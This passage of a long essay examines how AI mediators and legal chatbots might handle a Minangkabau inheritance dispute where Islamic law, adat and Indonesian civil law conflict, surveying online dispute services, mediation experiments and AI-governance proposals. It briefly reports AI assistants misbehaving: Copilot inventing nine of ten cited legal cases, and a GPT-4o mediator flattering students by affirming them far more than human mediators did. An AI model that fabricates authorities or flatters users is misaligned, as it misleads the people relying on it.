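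Data governance settles which community has authority, but not who speaks for it or whether all its members have a say. A council of uncles might record only their own account of women's claims to land. A secrecy rule that protects a people from outsiders can also keep a niece from finding out what she could claim.

A model may not need to store much customary law to mediate a dispute. It could ask the people a clan trusts to explain its rules, such as its elders, and use their answers for that dispute only. This would present the rules in the elders' own words and avoid treating one version of the custom as permanent. However, it is slower, and it does not help a niece who consults a chatbot alone because she is afraid to ask her uncle.

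*IslamicLegalBench* published only a fifth of its questions so that models could not learn the rest before being tested. A clan could go further by having its elders question a model in private and publish only their verdict on its answers.

### Knowing a rule and having standing to state it

Even a future model that knew every school of Islamic law and every clan's adat perfectly would lack standing to state the law. Standing is a legal system's own recognition that a person or body may pronounce what its rules require. A law professor may know a statute better than the judge, but only the judge's reading decides the case. Similarly, an anthropologist who has studied a clan for thirty years cannot rule on who may work the clan's field.

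*IslamicLegalBench* collects several statements about AI from Islamic authorities. Nahdlatul Ulama, Indonesia's largest Muslim organisation, prohibits chatbots from issuing fatwas, which are jurists' answers to questions of religious law, because AI lacks the wisdom and intuition of a human mufti. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues fatwas, warns that AI cannot tell true content from false. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy wants qualified scholars to check AI output on religious matters.

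Dar al-Ifta's objection concerns accuracy, so better models could weaken it. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the scholars who would check it, the case for checking has to rest on something other than accuracy. Nahdlatul Ulama's objection is partly about what kind of being may give a ruling. Classical jurists required a mufti to have moral integrity, and Atif and colleagues note that *ijtihad*, a jurist's independent reasoning, literally means striving to the utmost. In the Sunni tradition, a jurist who errs after a sincere effort still earns a reward. On this view, a model cannot qualify by scoring well, even if it outscores three professors, as Gemini did.

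People have long learned religious law from books, even though books have no integrity or intentions. Like a book, a model can report a rule without claiming to decide anyone's case. Some scholars accept AI on roughly these terms. Malaysian scholars recommend that a system name its legal tradition or give answers from several sources. Saudi Arabia has a "Fatwa Robot" that gives only rulings scholars have already approved and connects the user to a scholar for anything else.

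It is harder to report a rule without making a ruling when the question is about a particular family. Atif and colleagues distinguish a school's established rulings from fatwas, which are more specific to someone's circumstances. "The Compilation gives a widow one eighth if her husband left children" reports a rule that anyone can look up. "You are entitled to 45" applies that rule on the assumption that the field belonged to her husband. The distinction hardly matters for the house, because the son and his cousins accept the same division and can check the arithmetic, but the dispute over the field is entirely about whether the rule applies to it.

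The mediator has no authority under Islamic law, adat or civil law, and this puts the parties on a more equal footing than its knowledge does. It can tell the son what the Compilation says and still leave a religious judge to decide whether the field is part of the estate. It should likewise leave the content of adat to the elders, even when it thinks it knows the answer. If it sends the family to a judge for Islamic law but explains adat itself, it treats Islamic law as law that needs an authorised interpreter and adat as general knowledge.

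## What online dispute systems and legal chatbots do now

Most current services apply a single body of rules, which the operator chose in advance. Few would refer questions of Islamic law to a judge and questions of adat to a clan's elders.

Many of these services are forms of online dispute resolution (ODR), which is negotiation, mediation or adjudication through software, with or without a neutral human third party. In *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy trace ODR to the online trade of the 1990s. eBay built a partly automated process for buyers and sellers who lived too far apart to meet in court. Scholars called the software a "fourth party", alongside the two disputants and the human mediator. Courts and tribunals later adopted similar methods for small claims, evictions and family cases. Unlike a family dividing clan land,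 people who traded on eBay had already accepted the site's terms, so its designers hardly needed to ask whose law applied.

### Whose rules the services apply

| Service | Operator | Task | Rules | Who decides | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | Independent tribunal in British Columbia, Canada | Small claims, condominium, road accident and some other disputes | Provincial and Canadian law | The parties, or a tribunal member | 50,332 disputes closed by March 2026 |
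| amica | National Legal Aid, Australia | Helps separating couples divide property and plan parenting | Australian family law | The couple | Launched in 2020 |
| China Legal Services Web | China's Ministry of Justice | Writes legal opinions from a user's answers | Chinese state law | The user | About 4.8 million opinions by May 2024 |
| Village chatbots in Yunnan | Government legal service stations, with Baidu's Ernie model | Answer legal questions | Chinese state law | The user | More than 14,000 villages by late 2023 |
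| AI arbitrator | American Arbitration Association | Drafts awards in construction disputes | The parties' contract and special arbitration rules | A human arbitrator | Construction only in February 2026 |
| Magisterium AI | Longbeard, a technology company | Answers questions about Catholicism | Catholic Church documents | The user | Launched in 2023 |
| ChatGPT, Copilot and similar assistants | OpenAI, Microsoft and others | Answer almost any question | None declared | The user | In general use |

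The Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 as Canada's first online tribunal. People can begin with its Solution Explorer, a free tool that gives legal information tailored to their problem. The tribunal encourages the parties to settle, and one of its members decides the case if they don't. About 45% of the disputes it had closed by March 2026 ended in a withdrawal or a settlement by consent, and 24% in a member's decision. Another 23% ended in a default decision, which a tribunal usually makes when the other side never responds. Someone who stays silent because they do not accept the tribunal's authority could therefore lose by default.

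The Civil Resolution Tribunal would have to turn the Minangkabau family away. Its *About the CRT* lists the claims it accepts, and neither inheritance nor customary title to land is among them. In 2026 the tribunal published a plan for reconciliation with Indigenous peoples, and in a related consultation it acknowledged barriers to Indigenous representation among its staff and members. Appointing more Indigenous members would not by itself change the tribunal's use of provincial law.

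Australia's amica is for couples who separate on fairly good terms. They enter what they own and owe, and the software suggests a division based on their circumstances, what similar couples have agreed, and how Australian courts usually handle such cases. The couple can choose a different split, but a court can make it binding only if it finds the split just and equitable. A couple who both wanted to follow a religious rule could therefore write it into their agreement, within that limit, but they would be bargaining from a figure that reflects state law.

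China's services are the largest publicly run ones in the table. The government wants a legal adviser for each of the country's more than 690,000 villages, but China had only about 650,000 qualified lawyers in 2022, most of whom work outside the villages. Dai (2024), in *Who Wants a Robo-Lawyer Now?*, describes how the Ministry of Justice has used software to help fill the gap since 2018. In a divorce, for example, users of the ministry's website enter which spouse is starting the divorce, whether there are children and whether there has been violence. The software uses the answers to categorize the matter and produce an opinion several pages long, which explains the rules and the options of negotiation, mediation and litigation. Dai thought these opinions were much better than web search results, although nobody had rigorously checked their quality.

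Dai also suggested that so few people used the website because those with little education struggle with "a machine that insists they answer its rigid classification questions". The village chatbots in Yunnan let people ask in their own words, and they reportedly handled at least 620,000 consultations in their first few months. A villager can mention a local custom more easily to a chatbot than when answering fixed questions. But Dai supports such services partly because they would strengthen the rule of state law, so their operators probably do not want them to give custom equal weight.

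Private platforms can also bring state law into a dispute through their predictions. *A Framework for AI-Supported Mediation in Community-based Online Collaboration* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2025) mentions SAMA, an Indian service that analyses case data, predicts outcomes and suggests settlements. If a platform bases its predictions on court cases, they reflect the law those courts applied, even if the parties choose the settlement themselves.

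### Contracts, religious sources and general assistants

The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator gets its authority from the parties' agreement to use it. The association opened it in November 2025 to two-party construction disputes that need no witnesses (AAA-ICDR, 2025). The software summarises each side's case, and the parties check the summaries for accuracy. It then drafts an award, which a human arbitrator can revise before signing. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* calls this a supervised workflow. The association developed the tool from more than 1,500 of its own construction cases, according to Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions*.

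This service isn't meant for a dispute like the one over the field. The association has left cases with more than two parties, cross-border elements and "cultural nuances" to later phases. Still, showing the parties a summary, as the service does now, would be useful in West Sumatra. If the summary listed the field as part of the estate, the cousins could object before anyone relied on it.

Religious question-answering services usually declare their source, which is often their main attraction. Magisterium AI cites the church documents behind its answers, and Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot repeats rulings that scholars have approved. A service for Jewish law would also have to say which community's authorities it follows. These are declared defaults, so users know whose rules the answer applies. If the son asked an Islamic service how to divide the field, he would know the answer was Islamic,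 but he might not learn that his cousins had a claim under custom, because the service would declare its own system without describing the others.

General assistants have no declared framework, and either side can consult one before or during a case. Leitch (2026), in *The Inevitability of AI in Court*, describes a party before the Civil Resolution Tribunal who used Microsoft's Copilot for legal research. Nine of the ten cases it supplied did not exist. The tribunal now tells people, in *Can I use AI tools in evidence and arguments?*, not to rely on such tools for legal information and forbids them to cite invented cases or statutes. A tribunal can catch invented cases because anyone can look up a published judgment, but a tribunal member in another city would have nowhere to check if a chatbot invented a ruling by a clan's elders.

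### Early experiments with AI mediators

Researchers have tested language models as mediators since 2023. Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef (2023) built *LLMediator*, a chat platform in which GPT-4 could rewrite an angry message, draft a message for a human mediator to edit, or step into the conversation on its own. The sender of an angry message could accept the new version, change it or send the original. The researchers thought that letting GPT-4 step in on its own was risky and needed much more study.

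The model had instructions to rewrite messages in a less confrontational tone while keeping their content, but tone and content are hard to separate. In one example, a person who has lent a friend $1,000 calls them the worst friend ever and says "we are done". The rewritten message asks to settle the matter "as friends", although the sender has just ended the friendship. In West Sumatra, a niece might write that her cousin is stealing her grandmother's land. If the software turned this into a request to share the field fairly, it would replace a claim of ownership with an offer to divide the land.

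*Robots in the Middle* (Tan, Westermann and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4o's responses with those of human annotators in 50 short disputes that the researchers had written. Evaluators, who did not know which responses were the model's, rated its message as good as or better than the human one in 84% of the disputes. They preferred the model's choice of approach, such as calming the parties or narrowing the issues, in 22 disputes and the human's in 19, with nine ties. The annotators were among the researchers, and neither they nor the evaluators had mediation experience. No real disputants read the messages, so the test could not show whether any of them would have helped settle a dispute.

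One of the 50 disputes was about an embarrassing photograph on social media. The human annotator told the poster to delete it because keeping it up without consent was illegal. The model suggested posting a different picture that they both found funny, and the evaluator preferred that message. In Waldman's terms, the human advocated a norm, while the model's message invited the parties to make their own. Evaluators generally marked the humans down for assigning fault or pressing a particular solution. This is a reasonable view of a mediator's job, but it can reward a model for leaving out a right that one of the parties has.

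### Tests with people in the dispute

OpenAI has since replaced the models in both of those studies, and in newer experiments people take part in the conversation. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people played a seller in a quarrel over a basketball jersey, and GPT-4o played the angry buyer. Some disputes had a mediator based on GPT-5, some had an untrained human mediator and some had none.

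The sellers' negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1 after the AI mediator's messages, but did not fall significantly after the human mediators'. Another language model scored the emotions, and its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings. Disputes ended without a deal 47% of the time with the AI mediator, 54% with no mediator and 58% with a human one. These differences could easily be due to chance, so the drop in negative emotion did not clearly lead to more settlements.

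The mediator's effect could also be different between two humans, because the AI buyer may have been harder to satisfy than a person. In *Emotionally-Aware Agents for Dispute Resolution*, Rakshit, Hale and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,025 disputes over the same jersey in which people played both sides, and only 19% ended without a deal.

In Hale and Gratch's study, the AI mediator proposed a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the humans. There was weaker evidence that it helped the two sides find better deals when their priorities differed. Proposing trade-offs suited this dispute, which was over a jersey, because both sides accepted that the refund, the reviews and the apologies were all negotiable. They also gave each item points to show how much it mattered, which the mediator could see. An elder who regards clan land as non-negotiable could not honestly assign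 it points. Hale and Gratch also warn that language models may take too Western a view and could make disputes between cultures worse.

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, tested the private conversation that a mediator may have with each party before they meet. They asked 38 students to prepare for a dispute between roommates about chores, noise and guests. Twenty talked to a system built on GPT-4o and 18 to a professional mediator. Afterward, both groups trusted their mediator more and were more confident in the outcome. The AI was better than the professional at inferring what the students wanted. Neither mediator made students feel significantly better prepared to understand their roommates.

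The AI also agreed with students too much. About 37% of its messages affirmed what the student said, compared with 19% for the professionals. Students who talked to the AI then rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who talked to a human rated them as less important. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that affirmation hardens people's positions. When Bergen and Kraus rewrote the instructions to make the AI challenge vague answers, it affirmed students in only about 17% of its messages. If the son consulted an agreeable assistant before the family meeting, he might become more certain about the field, even if the assistant never misstated a rule.

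### Parties who reject each other's law

None of these experiments had parties who rejected each other's law. In some of the tests about legal disputes, the researchers fixed the law before the mediation began. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reconstruct 972 real cases, apparently all Chinese, from published books on mediation. About 16% concern estates and land. The researchers first extracted the facts and the applicable legal clauses, and held both constant so that the model could not invent any. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents anyone in the conversation from disputing which law applies.

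Wei and colleagues score a mediator partly by how far each party moves through four stages adapted from a theory of behaviour change. A cousin who never moved from the clan's position would presumably lower the mediator's score, even if the clan's law allowed no other position. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) has a similar limit. It compares the legal grounds given by a simulated mediator with a list from human experts, so a mediator would get no credit for raising a custom that the experts had left out. *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025), which covers online flame wars, draws up separate principles for judging each conversation, and human annotators check them before another model applies them. That method could work for a dispute between two systems of law if the annotators included people who knew both.

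The test closest to the Minangkabau case concerns culture rather than law. For *CC-Mediation*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 1,661 conversations between characters from different countries who disagree about a value, such as what makes a good neighbour. The researchers score a mediator using a six-stage theory of how people respond to cultural difference. In the early stages, people deny the difference, feel threatened by it or play it down. In the later stages, they accept the other culture as equally valid and learn to see things from its perspective. A mediator does well if the person it addresses moves towards the later stages and stays there.

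The six models in the test were poor at judging when to step in. Asked to pick the right moment from six options, they chose correctly in 11% to 36% of conversations, compared with about 17% for guessing. Most of them stepped in too early. Their weak mediation does not seem to come from ignorance, because in three of the models the researchers could usually read the speaker's stage from the model's internal activity before it wrote anything. That signal faded as the model composed its reply. Further training raised those three models' timing accuracy to more than 91%. All six models are now old, and newer ones may do better without special training.

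The test's goal is less suitable for a dispute about law. The son could accept that adat is as valid for his cousins as Islamic law is for him, and still believe that his father owned the field. He would reach a high stage on the scale, but the dispute would be no closer to being resolved. Lee and colleagues also point out that a polite person may voice acceptance without feeling it. They warn against using the theory to suppress legitimate disagreement by labelling it ethnocentric.

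Researchers could fill this gap by adapting the jersey experiment. They could give one player the son's account of the field and the other the cousins', teach each player the law behind their account, and leave the mediator to draw up the list of issues. The main measure would be how often the mediator listed the field as part of the estate before asking who owned it. Researchers could also ask players on each side whether the mediator had described their law correctly.

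### Indonesian mediation goes online

Courts and communities have begun to hold human-led mediation online. A 2022 regulation from Indonesia's Supreme Court allows electronic mediation in court cases if the parties want it. A 2016 regulation already let a court mediator bring in religious or customary leaders with the parties' consent. An elder in a Minangkabau village could therefore join a video call with a son who works in Jakarta. This helps the Minangkabau, whose men have traditionally left home to earn a living.

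A village council's procedure is harder to move online because it includes questioning the two sides separately. On a video call, nobody can be sure who else is in the room with a niece while she answers. Software would keep a fuller record than many customary forums do, which would help her if she later appealed. But a company or a court, rather than the clan, would then hold that record.

A summary of such a meeting could also omit what insiders consider important. Cho and colleagues interviewed 14 Wikipedia editors about disputes on the site and showed them AI summaries of the discussions. The editors said the summaries often missed details specific to their community. A summary of a clan's meeting would probably miss more, because clans usually don't publish their rules or keep records of past arguments as Wikipedia does, so a model has less to learn from.

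### How far judges would let AI go

Senior judges have mostly discussed AI in courts rather than in mediation, but some of the conditions they set for its use apply to both. Sir Geoffrey Vos, then Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales, said in June 2023 that AI might in time take some minor decisions. He wanted the parties to know which decisions a machine had made and to be able to appeal to a human judge. He doubted that people would ever accept a machine's decision on something as personal as a child's welfare.

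A mediator makes no decision that a party could appeal, so the nearest equivalent to Vos's second condition is the freedom to leave the mediation and take the dispute to a person. This helps only parties who have access to another way of resolving the dispute.

John Roberts, the chief justice of the United States, wrote in his annual report for 2023 that much in a courtroom can depend on a shaking hand or a moment's hesitation. An AI mediator that works through text can't detect either. If it asks a woman whether she agrees freely, she could type the same "yes" whether or not her uncle is standing behind her.

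A court may also refuse to enforce a decision that relied too heavily on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an arbitrator's award for this reason. The article also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance in an award without obvious errors. It is therefore important that the human arbitrator in the American Arbitration Association's service examines the draft rather than merely signing it.

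### One framework, and what the intake form leaves out

A service that applies one body of law has advantages. Users can learn the rules beforehand, similar cases should get similar answers, and a court can enforce the result more easily because it knows which law the service applied. If the daughter in West Sumatra wants to know what a religious court would probably award her, a service that openly applies the Compilation is more useful to her than one that describes three systems without choosing between them.

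Critics can reply that an intake form may exclude one party's system of law or custom before mediation begins. If the family's form asks only about an estate and its heirs, a mediator who reads the file may never learn that anyone disputed who owned the field. Mediators do not always correct this by talking with the parties beforehand. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 61% had no substantive discussion with the parties before the first session in family cases, and 34% had none in civil cases.

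There is little direct evidence of how often this happens. Dai's complaint about rigid questions concerned users with little education, not users who follow another law, though the two groups may overlap in a village. An operator could measure it by giving half its users a blank text box before the usual form and counting how many of them describe a claim that the form has no place for.

A single framework is easiest to defend when the service turns away disputes that its rules do not cover, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal would with an inheritance dispute. The family loses some time, but their dispute is unchanged. A single framework is also easy to defend when both sides have chosen it, as when a couple sign up for amica together. It is much harder to defend if the son picks a service and sends his cousins a link, because they must then either accept his categories or stay away and risk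 looking as if they have no answer.

An operator can address much of the complaint without giving up its framework. It could ask each side what happened before asking them to classify it, and let both correct the summary. If the cousins then said the field belonged to the clan, the operator could still help divide the house and tell the family that its service's rules could not settle who owned the field. The son might fairly object that anyone could now block a claim by naming another law, so the operator should also tell both sides which court could hear the dispute over the field if they cannot agree.

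## Competing answers to which system should take priority

An operator that builds a service on one body of law has already decided which system prevails, usually without giving a reason. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for at least five different answers. An AI mediator could put state law first, follow the parties' own choice, borrow the method that courts use to choose between the laws of different countries, insist only on standards that all the systems share, or refuse to rank the systems.

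### State law first

1. When people disagree about whose rules apply, an AI should follow rules that come from a public process and that people can challenge.
2. State law comes from such a process, and religious and customary law do not.
3. State officials enforce state law against people who refuse to comply, so advice based on any other law may turn out to be worthless.
4. An AI should therefore put state law first.

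Much of the case comes from two proposals about AI in general. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should build AI agents to refuse illegal orders. It uses "AI agents" to mean systems that do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critique, restates the argument as requiring an agent to refuse even when the illegal act would serve the person it works for. The argument relies on the law of agency, under which anyone who acts for somebody else keeps an independent duty to obey the law.

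Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, add an argument about legitimacy. Private companies write most of the rules that AI systems now follow, with little say from the public, whereas legislators and judges in a democracy ideally work in the open, give reasons and answer to the public.

Neither group was writing about disputes over a family's rice field. O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with high-stakes settings such as government, and with core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Relatives who agree to leave a field with the clan break none of these laws. *Law Following AI 1 Sequence Introduction and Structure*, an early post about the idea, covers only "some defined set of human-originating rules" and does not specify whose. Adat would qualify, but a devout Muslim might deny that the Qur'an's inheritance shares originated with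 humans.

Kolt and colleagues treat the choice of jurisdiction as an unsettled design question. An AI system might follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, or where the people it affects live. Legislators, courts, developers or users might make that choice, and the system could apply it using location data or contract terms. For a family in West Sumatra, most of these options lead to Indonesian law, although a rule based on server location could apply Virginia law to the family's rice field if the servers were there. These options all select law by place, so they don't settle which of the family's three systems takes priority when all three operate in the same place. Kolt and colleagues list areas of law ranging from property and tort to constitutional and international law, but not religious or customary law.

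The claim that state law comes from a process people can challenge is the easiest to dispute in a former colony. The Dutch brought the Civil Code into force in the Indies in 1848, mainly for Europeans, and Minangkabau villagers had no say in it. A village council that works by consensus may give its members more influence over adat than they have over a national statute.

A defender of state law can reply that a rule's origin matters less than whether people can challenge or change it now. Indonesia's elected parliament could repeal the Code, and citizens can challenge it in the Constitutional Court. A niece may have less chance of changing what the titled men of her lineage decide. This is a good reply where minorities sometimes win, but a group that loses every vote in a national parliament has little reason to accept it.

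Kolt and colleagues are certain that an AI should not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are unsure about less extreme cases, such as a tax that mainly harms a minority too weak politically to change it. They also worry that an AI free to choose which laws to follow would undermine the rule of law. They do not discuss colonial law, but the Civil Code seems to belong among the less extreme cases. Its inheritance articles ignore where an asset came from, which is what matters most under adat.

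Putting state law first would not give the widow and daughter 120 each, because Indonesia sends Muslims to the religious courts. The rule helps the family identify which courts could settle who owned the field, but it does not determine the owner.

### The parties' own choice

1. Adults may divide their own property as they like, within the limits of mandatory law.
2. People who may choose the result may also choose the rules that lead to it.
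3. The people in a dispute can agree on which rules to use.
4. An AI should therefore apply whichever system they choose.

This argument works well when one person wants advice. If the daughter asks for her share under Islamic law, the AI can work it out for her, and nobody else loses anything. It fails in mediation because it depends on the relatives agreeing about which rules to use, and they are in dispute largely because they disagree about that.

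A vote would not settle which law applies, because someone must first decide who may vote, and that depends on whether the field belongs to the heirs or the clan. If only the heirs vote, the widow and daughter outvote the son, civil law wins, and each of the three takes 120. If three of the sister's children also vote, custom gets three votes, civil law two and Islamic law one. Giving everyone a veto favours whoever prefers the law that applies when they disagree, as the Greek rule of 2018 favours the civil code.

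Defenders of choice can answer that people who cannot agree on a law may still agree on who should choose one. The son and his cousins might all trust a religious teacher who also holds a clan title to decide which rules govern the field. This is probably the best version of the answer, but it requires that such a person exist and that each relative accept the teacher without pressure from the others.

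The dead man could also have left the field to the sister's children by a will that his son would find hard to reject, because the son's own system allows it. Article 195 of the Compilation lets a Muslim leave up to a third of the estate by will without the heirs' consent. The field is worth exactly a third of the 360, and the sister's children are not heirs. Clan elders might still have objected, because such a will implies that the field was his to give. Since he left no will, an AI that tried to guess his wishes would be choosing for him.

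### Rules for choosing among laws

Courts have long experience of deciding between conflicting laws. Under private international law, judges usually choose between different countries' laws in three steps.

The judge first classifies the issue, for example as one of contract, marriage or inheritance, and this choice can decide the case. In 1889 an appeal court in Algiers, then under French rule, decided the case now known as *Anton v Bartolo*. A couple had married in Malta and moved to Algeria, where the husband bought land and later died. If his widow's claim to the land concerned inheritance, French law applied because the land was in Algeria, and she would receive nothing. If it concerned property between spouses, the law of Malta applied and gave her a share. The judges classified the claim as one of marital property, and she won.

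The judge then looks for the connecting factor, a fact that links that kind of issue to one legal system. For ownership of land it is normally the land's location, and for inheritance it is often the dead person's last home or nationality. Finally, the judge applies a public-policy exception, the same kind of limit that the Vienna court placed on the merchants' arbitration award.

The argument for giving this method to an AI is as follows.

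1. Courts can choose between the laws of two states without claiming that one state's law is better.
2. They do this by classifying the issue, finding a connecting factor and applying a public-policy exception.
3. The same steps can choose between state, religious and customary law.
4. An AI should therefore use them when the parties appeal to different systems.

Indonesia used this method within a single territory under Dutch rule. The law divided the population into Europeans, "Natives" and "Foreign Orientals", each with different private law, and lawyers developed intergentile law (*intergentiel recht*) for dealings between the groups. Everyone lived in the same place, so location could not serve as a connecting factor, and the rules relied on a person's group or the legal status of the land. Land held under adat generally stayed under adat whoever acquired it, which would help the cousins.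 But a connecting factor can favour one side without seeming to. Under an 1898 regulation on mixed marriages, for example, a wife took on her husband's legal status, so his law always prevailed.

In *Global Legal Pluralism* (2012), the American legal scholar Paul Schiff Berman argues that people belong to several communities at once, including religious and ethnic ones, and that judges deciding which law to apply should consider the norms of every community with a real tie to the dispute, even norms that no state made. A judge may still refuse to apply a community's norms, but should first take them seriously and explain why other considerations outweigh them. Berman values this partly because the losing community gets a reason for the decision and remains part of the argument.

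The son and his cousins in West Sumatra are all Muslim, Minangkabau and Indonesian, so the connecting factor would have to be something about the property rather than ties to a community. If an AI classifies the dispute over the field as a matter of inheritance, it will probably look to the dead man's religion and apply Islamic law. If it classifies the dispute as a matter of ownership, it will look at how he came to hold the field and apply adat. The son gains or loses 70 depending on this classification, even though adat hardly distinguishes inheritance from ownership.

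Private international lawyers have a partial answer, because they face the same problem when the laws of different states conflict. They usually settle ownership first, under the law that governs the asset, since an heir can inherit only what the dead person owned. The son cannot easily object that settling ownership first is foreign to his own system, because the Compilation limits the estate in the same way. He can still argue that Islamic law should determine what a Muslim owns. If he loses that argument, the method leads to the compromise that the region's leaders endorse.

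Public policy is harder to transfer to an AI. A judge refuses results that offend the principles of the judge's own state, but an AI mediator does not belong to a state, so its principles would have to come from another source. A Dutch court might object to giving a daughter half her brother's share, while Indonesia's religious courts accept that ratio. If the AI uses its developer's principles, a company in California decides which of the family's rules are too offensive to apply.

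### A minimum that every system shares

If an AI needs some principles of its own, it could limit itself to those that nobody reasonably rejects.

1. Some standards bind people whatever legal system they follow.
2. Human rights are such standards.
3. An AI that insists only on human rights does not take sides between legal systems.
4. An AI should therefore protect human rights and leave everything else to the parties.

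Kolt and colleagues mention human rights as one possible response to unjust national laws. International agreements give human rights a broader basis than any one country's statutes, and they rule out the worst results. The claim that human rights are neutral between legal systems is much weaker.

Indonesia joined the United Nations convention on discrimination against women in 1984, and the committee that monitors the convention has objected to laws under which women inherit less than men. If the AI required equal treatment of the son and daughter in dividing the house, the son would lose 35 to his sister because of a standard he may not accept. The 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports those peoples' rights to land they have traditionally owned. Whether it covers the Minangkabau is debatable, but if it does, it helps the cousins. A strict equality test could count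 against the cousins too, since their custom passes clan land only through women.

A defender can answer that a minimum is supposed to change some results, because people need protection from the systems they live under. The defender can add that some Muslims argue for equal shares from within Islam, as some of the Compilation's drafters did, so equality is not simply an outsider's demand. This seems a good defence of human rights, but a defender who makes it can no longer claim that human rights do not take sides. The son is entitled to hear that the AI has adopted a standard that costs him 35, and why.

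The British philosopher Stuart Hampshire defended a much less demanding minimum in *Justice Is Conflict* (2000). He thought people would always disagree about what a just society looks like, but argued that they share one idea of fairness, which lawyers express as *audi alteram partem*, "hear the other side". Anyone making a difficult decision alone weighs the reasons for and against it, and councils, courts and parliaments do the same in public. So even people with opposed ideas of the good already understand why a decision-maker should listen to both sides.

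The traditions in West Sumatra fit this claim well. The adat council questions both sides before reaching a conclusion. In a well-known Islamic report, the Prophet Muhammad sent his cousin Ali to Yemen as a judge and told him not to decide a case until he had heard the second party.

But hearing both sides requires someone to decide who the sides are, and legal systems differ on that. Under adat, a senior uncle may speak for the whole lineage, including the niece who works the field. Under the Compilation, the sister's children are not heirs and may seem to have no place in a discussion of inheritance. The systems also differ on what can be disputed. A religious judge will hear both sides on whether the father owned the field, but not on whether the Qur'an gives a widow the right fraction.

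Hampshire's defenders could reply that who counts as a party can be decided at a separate hearing. An AI could invite anyone who claims an interest in the field, hear the niece as well as her uncle, and decide afterwards whose claims overlap. Not every tradition accepts this, since an uncle may regard a separate hearing for his niece as an insult, but it requires much less of each system than equal inheritance would. It is also useful in practice, because an AI that had to hear the cousins first could not begin by listing the field as part of the estate. But a fair hearing does not determine each person's share, so the family still has to divide the property.

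### No ranking at all

Since none of these methods is fully neutral, an AI might describe each system on its own terms without saying which should take priority. Two writers provide the main support for this position.

The American legal scholar Robert Cover argued in *Nomos and Narrative* (1983) that communities constantly create law through shared stories and commitments. He wrote that judges "characteristically do not create law, but kill it", because they declare one of these many bodies of law to be the law and use the state's force against the rest.

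The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) that standards of good reasoning develop within traditions, so no standard stands outside all of them. Even a name can belong to one side. MacIntyre's example is a city in Northern Ireland, called Doire Columcille in Irish and Londonderry by those who settled it from England. A speaker who uses either name adopts part of one community's account of the place, much as a speaker who says "the estate" adopts part of the son's account.

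1. A decision-maker who picks one legal tradition over another suppresses the one that loses.
2. No standard independent of every tradition can show which one deserves to win.
3. An AI should not suppress a tradition without such a standard.
4. An AI should therefore describe each tradition in its own terms and rank none of them.

The first claim may seem not to apply to a mediator, who cannot enforce a decision. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) nevertheless compares AI models to judges, because they interpret language and choose among possible courses of action, and asks whose values guide them when the rules don't settle a question. A chatbot might weaken a custom by giving the same answer to every family in the province, even though a single answer could not end it.

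Neither Cover nor MacIntyre fully supports the conclusion. Cover did not think courts should avoid choosing. In the same essay, he discussed a Supreme Court decision that denied tax exemptions to Bob Jones University, a religious institution that banned interracial dating. He criticised the judges for relying on the powers of tax officials instead of committing to a constitutional principle against subsidising racism. He wanted judges who suppress a community's law to do it openly and for a reason strong enough to justify it.

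MacIntyre rejected relativism. He thought a tradition could run into problems it could not solve by its own standards, and that its followers might then recognise that a rival tradition explained the failure better. On this view, the son and his cousins could learn each other's tradition well enough to change their minds, although this would probably take much longer than a mediation.

The more practical objection is that presenting the systems as equals misleads people about what will happen to them. Suppose the AI describes all three in equally respectful terms. The daughter thinks she can choose among them and wants the 120 she would get under the civil code, so she refuses her brother's offer to settle for 90. The courts then find that the clan owned the field and award her 70, from which she has to pay her costs. The AI told her nothing false, but she would have been better off with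 a less even-handed adviser who told her how courts decide such cases.

Defenders can reply that enforceability is a fact about how officials behave, and an AI can report it without ranking the systems. The AI could tell the daughter that a court is unlikely to award her 120, and add that this does not settle what she deserves. It should also report the consequences other systems impose. A clan can withdraw its help from a son who sells a field, and a believer may fear God's judgement more than legal enforcement.

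This reply makes the position defensible but also changes it, because information about what courts would do will influence the bargaining more than a description of each system's ideals. The son's lawyer already knows what a court would do, so an AI that withheld this information would mainly disadvantage the relatives without a lawyer. It would be irresponsible for an AI to treat the systems as equal in effect, even if it declines to say which is superior.

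### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the principles they want their models to follow. Neither company discusses this kind of conflict between state law and custom, but their principles on law, contested values and fairness suggest how their models should handle one.

Anthropic calls *Claude's Constitution* (2026) the final authority on its vision for Claude. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes it as an 84-page text written chiefly for Claude itself. The constitution covers Anthropic's general-purpose models, so a model built specially for mediation might follow somewhat different principles.

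Anthropic wants Claude to behave like a conscientious professional, which includes following relevant laws and standards, but it does not make local law supreme. It lists the rule of law and legitimate authority among the values Claude should weigh, along with human relationships, communities and traditions, and does not rank them. It also wants people's conscience and decency, and Claude's, to act as a safeguard if the law permits something terrible.

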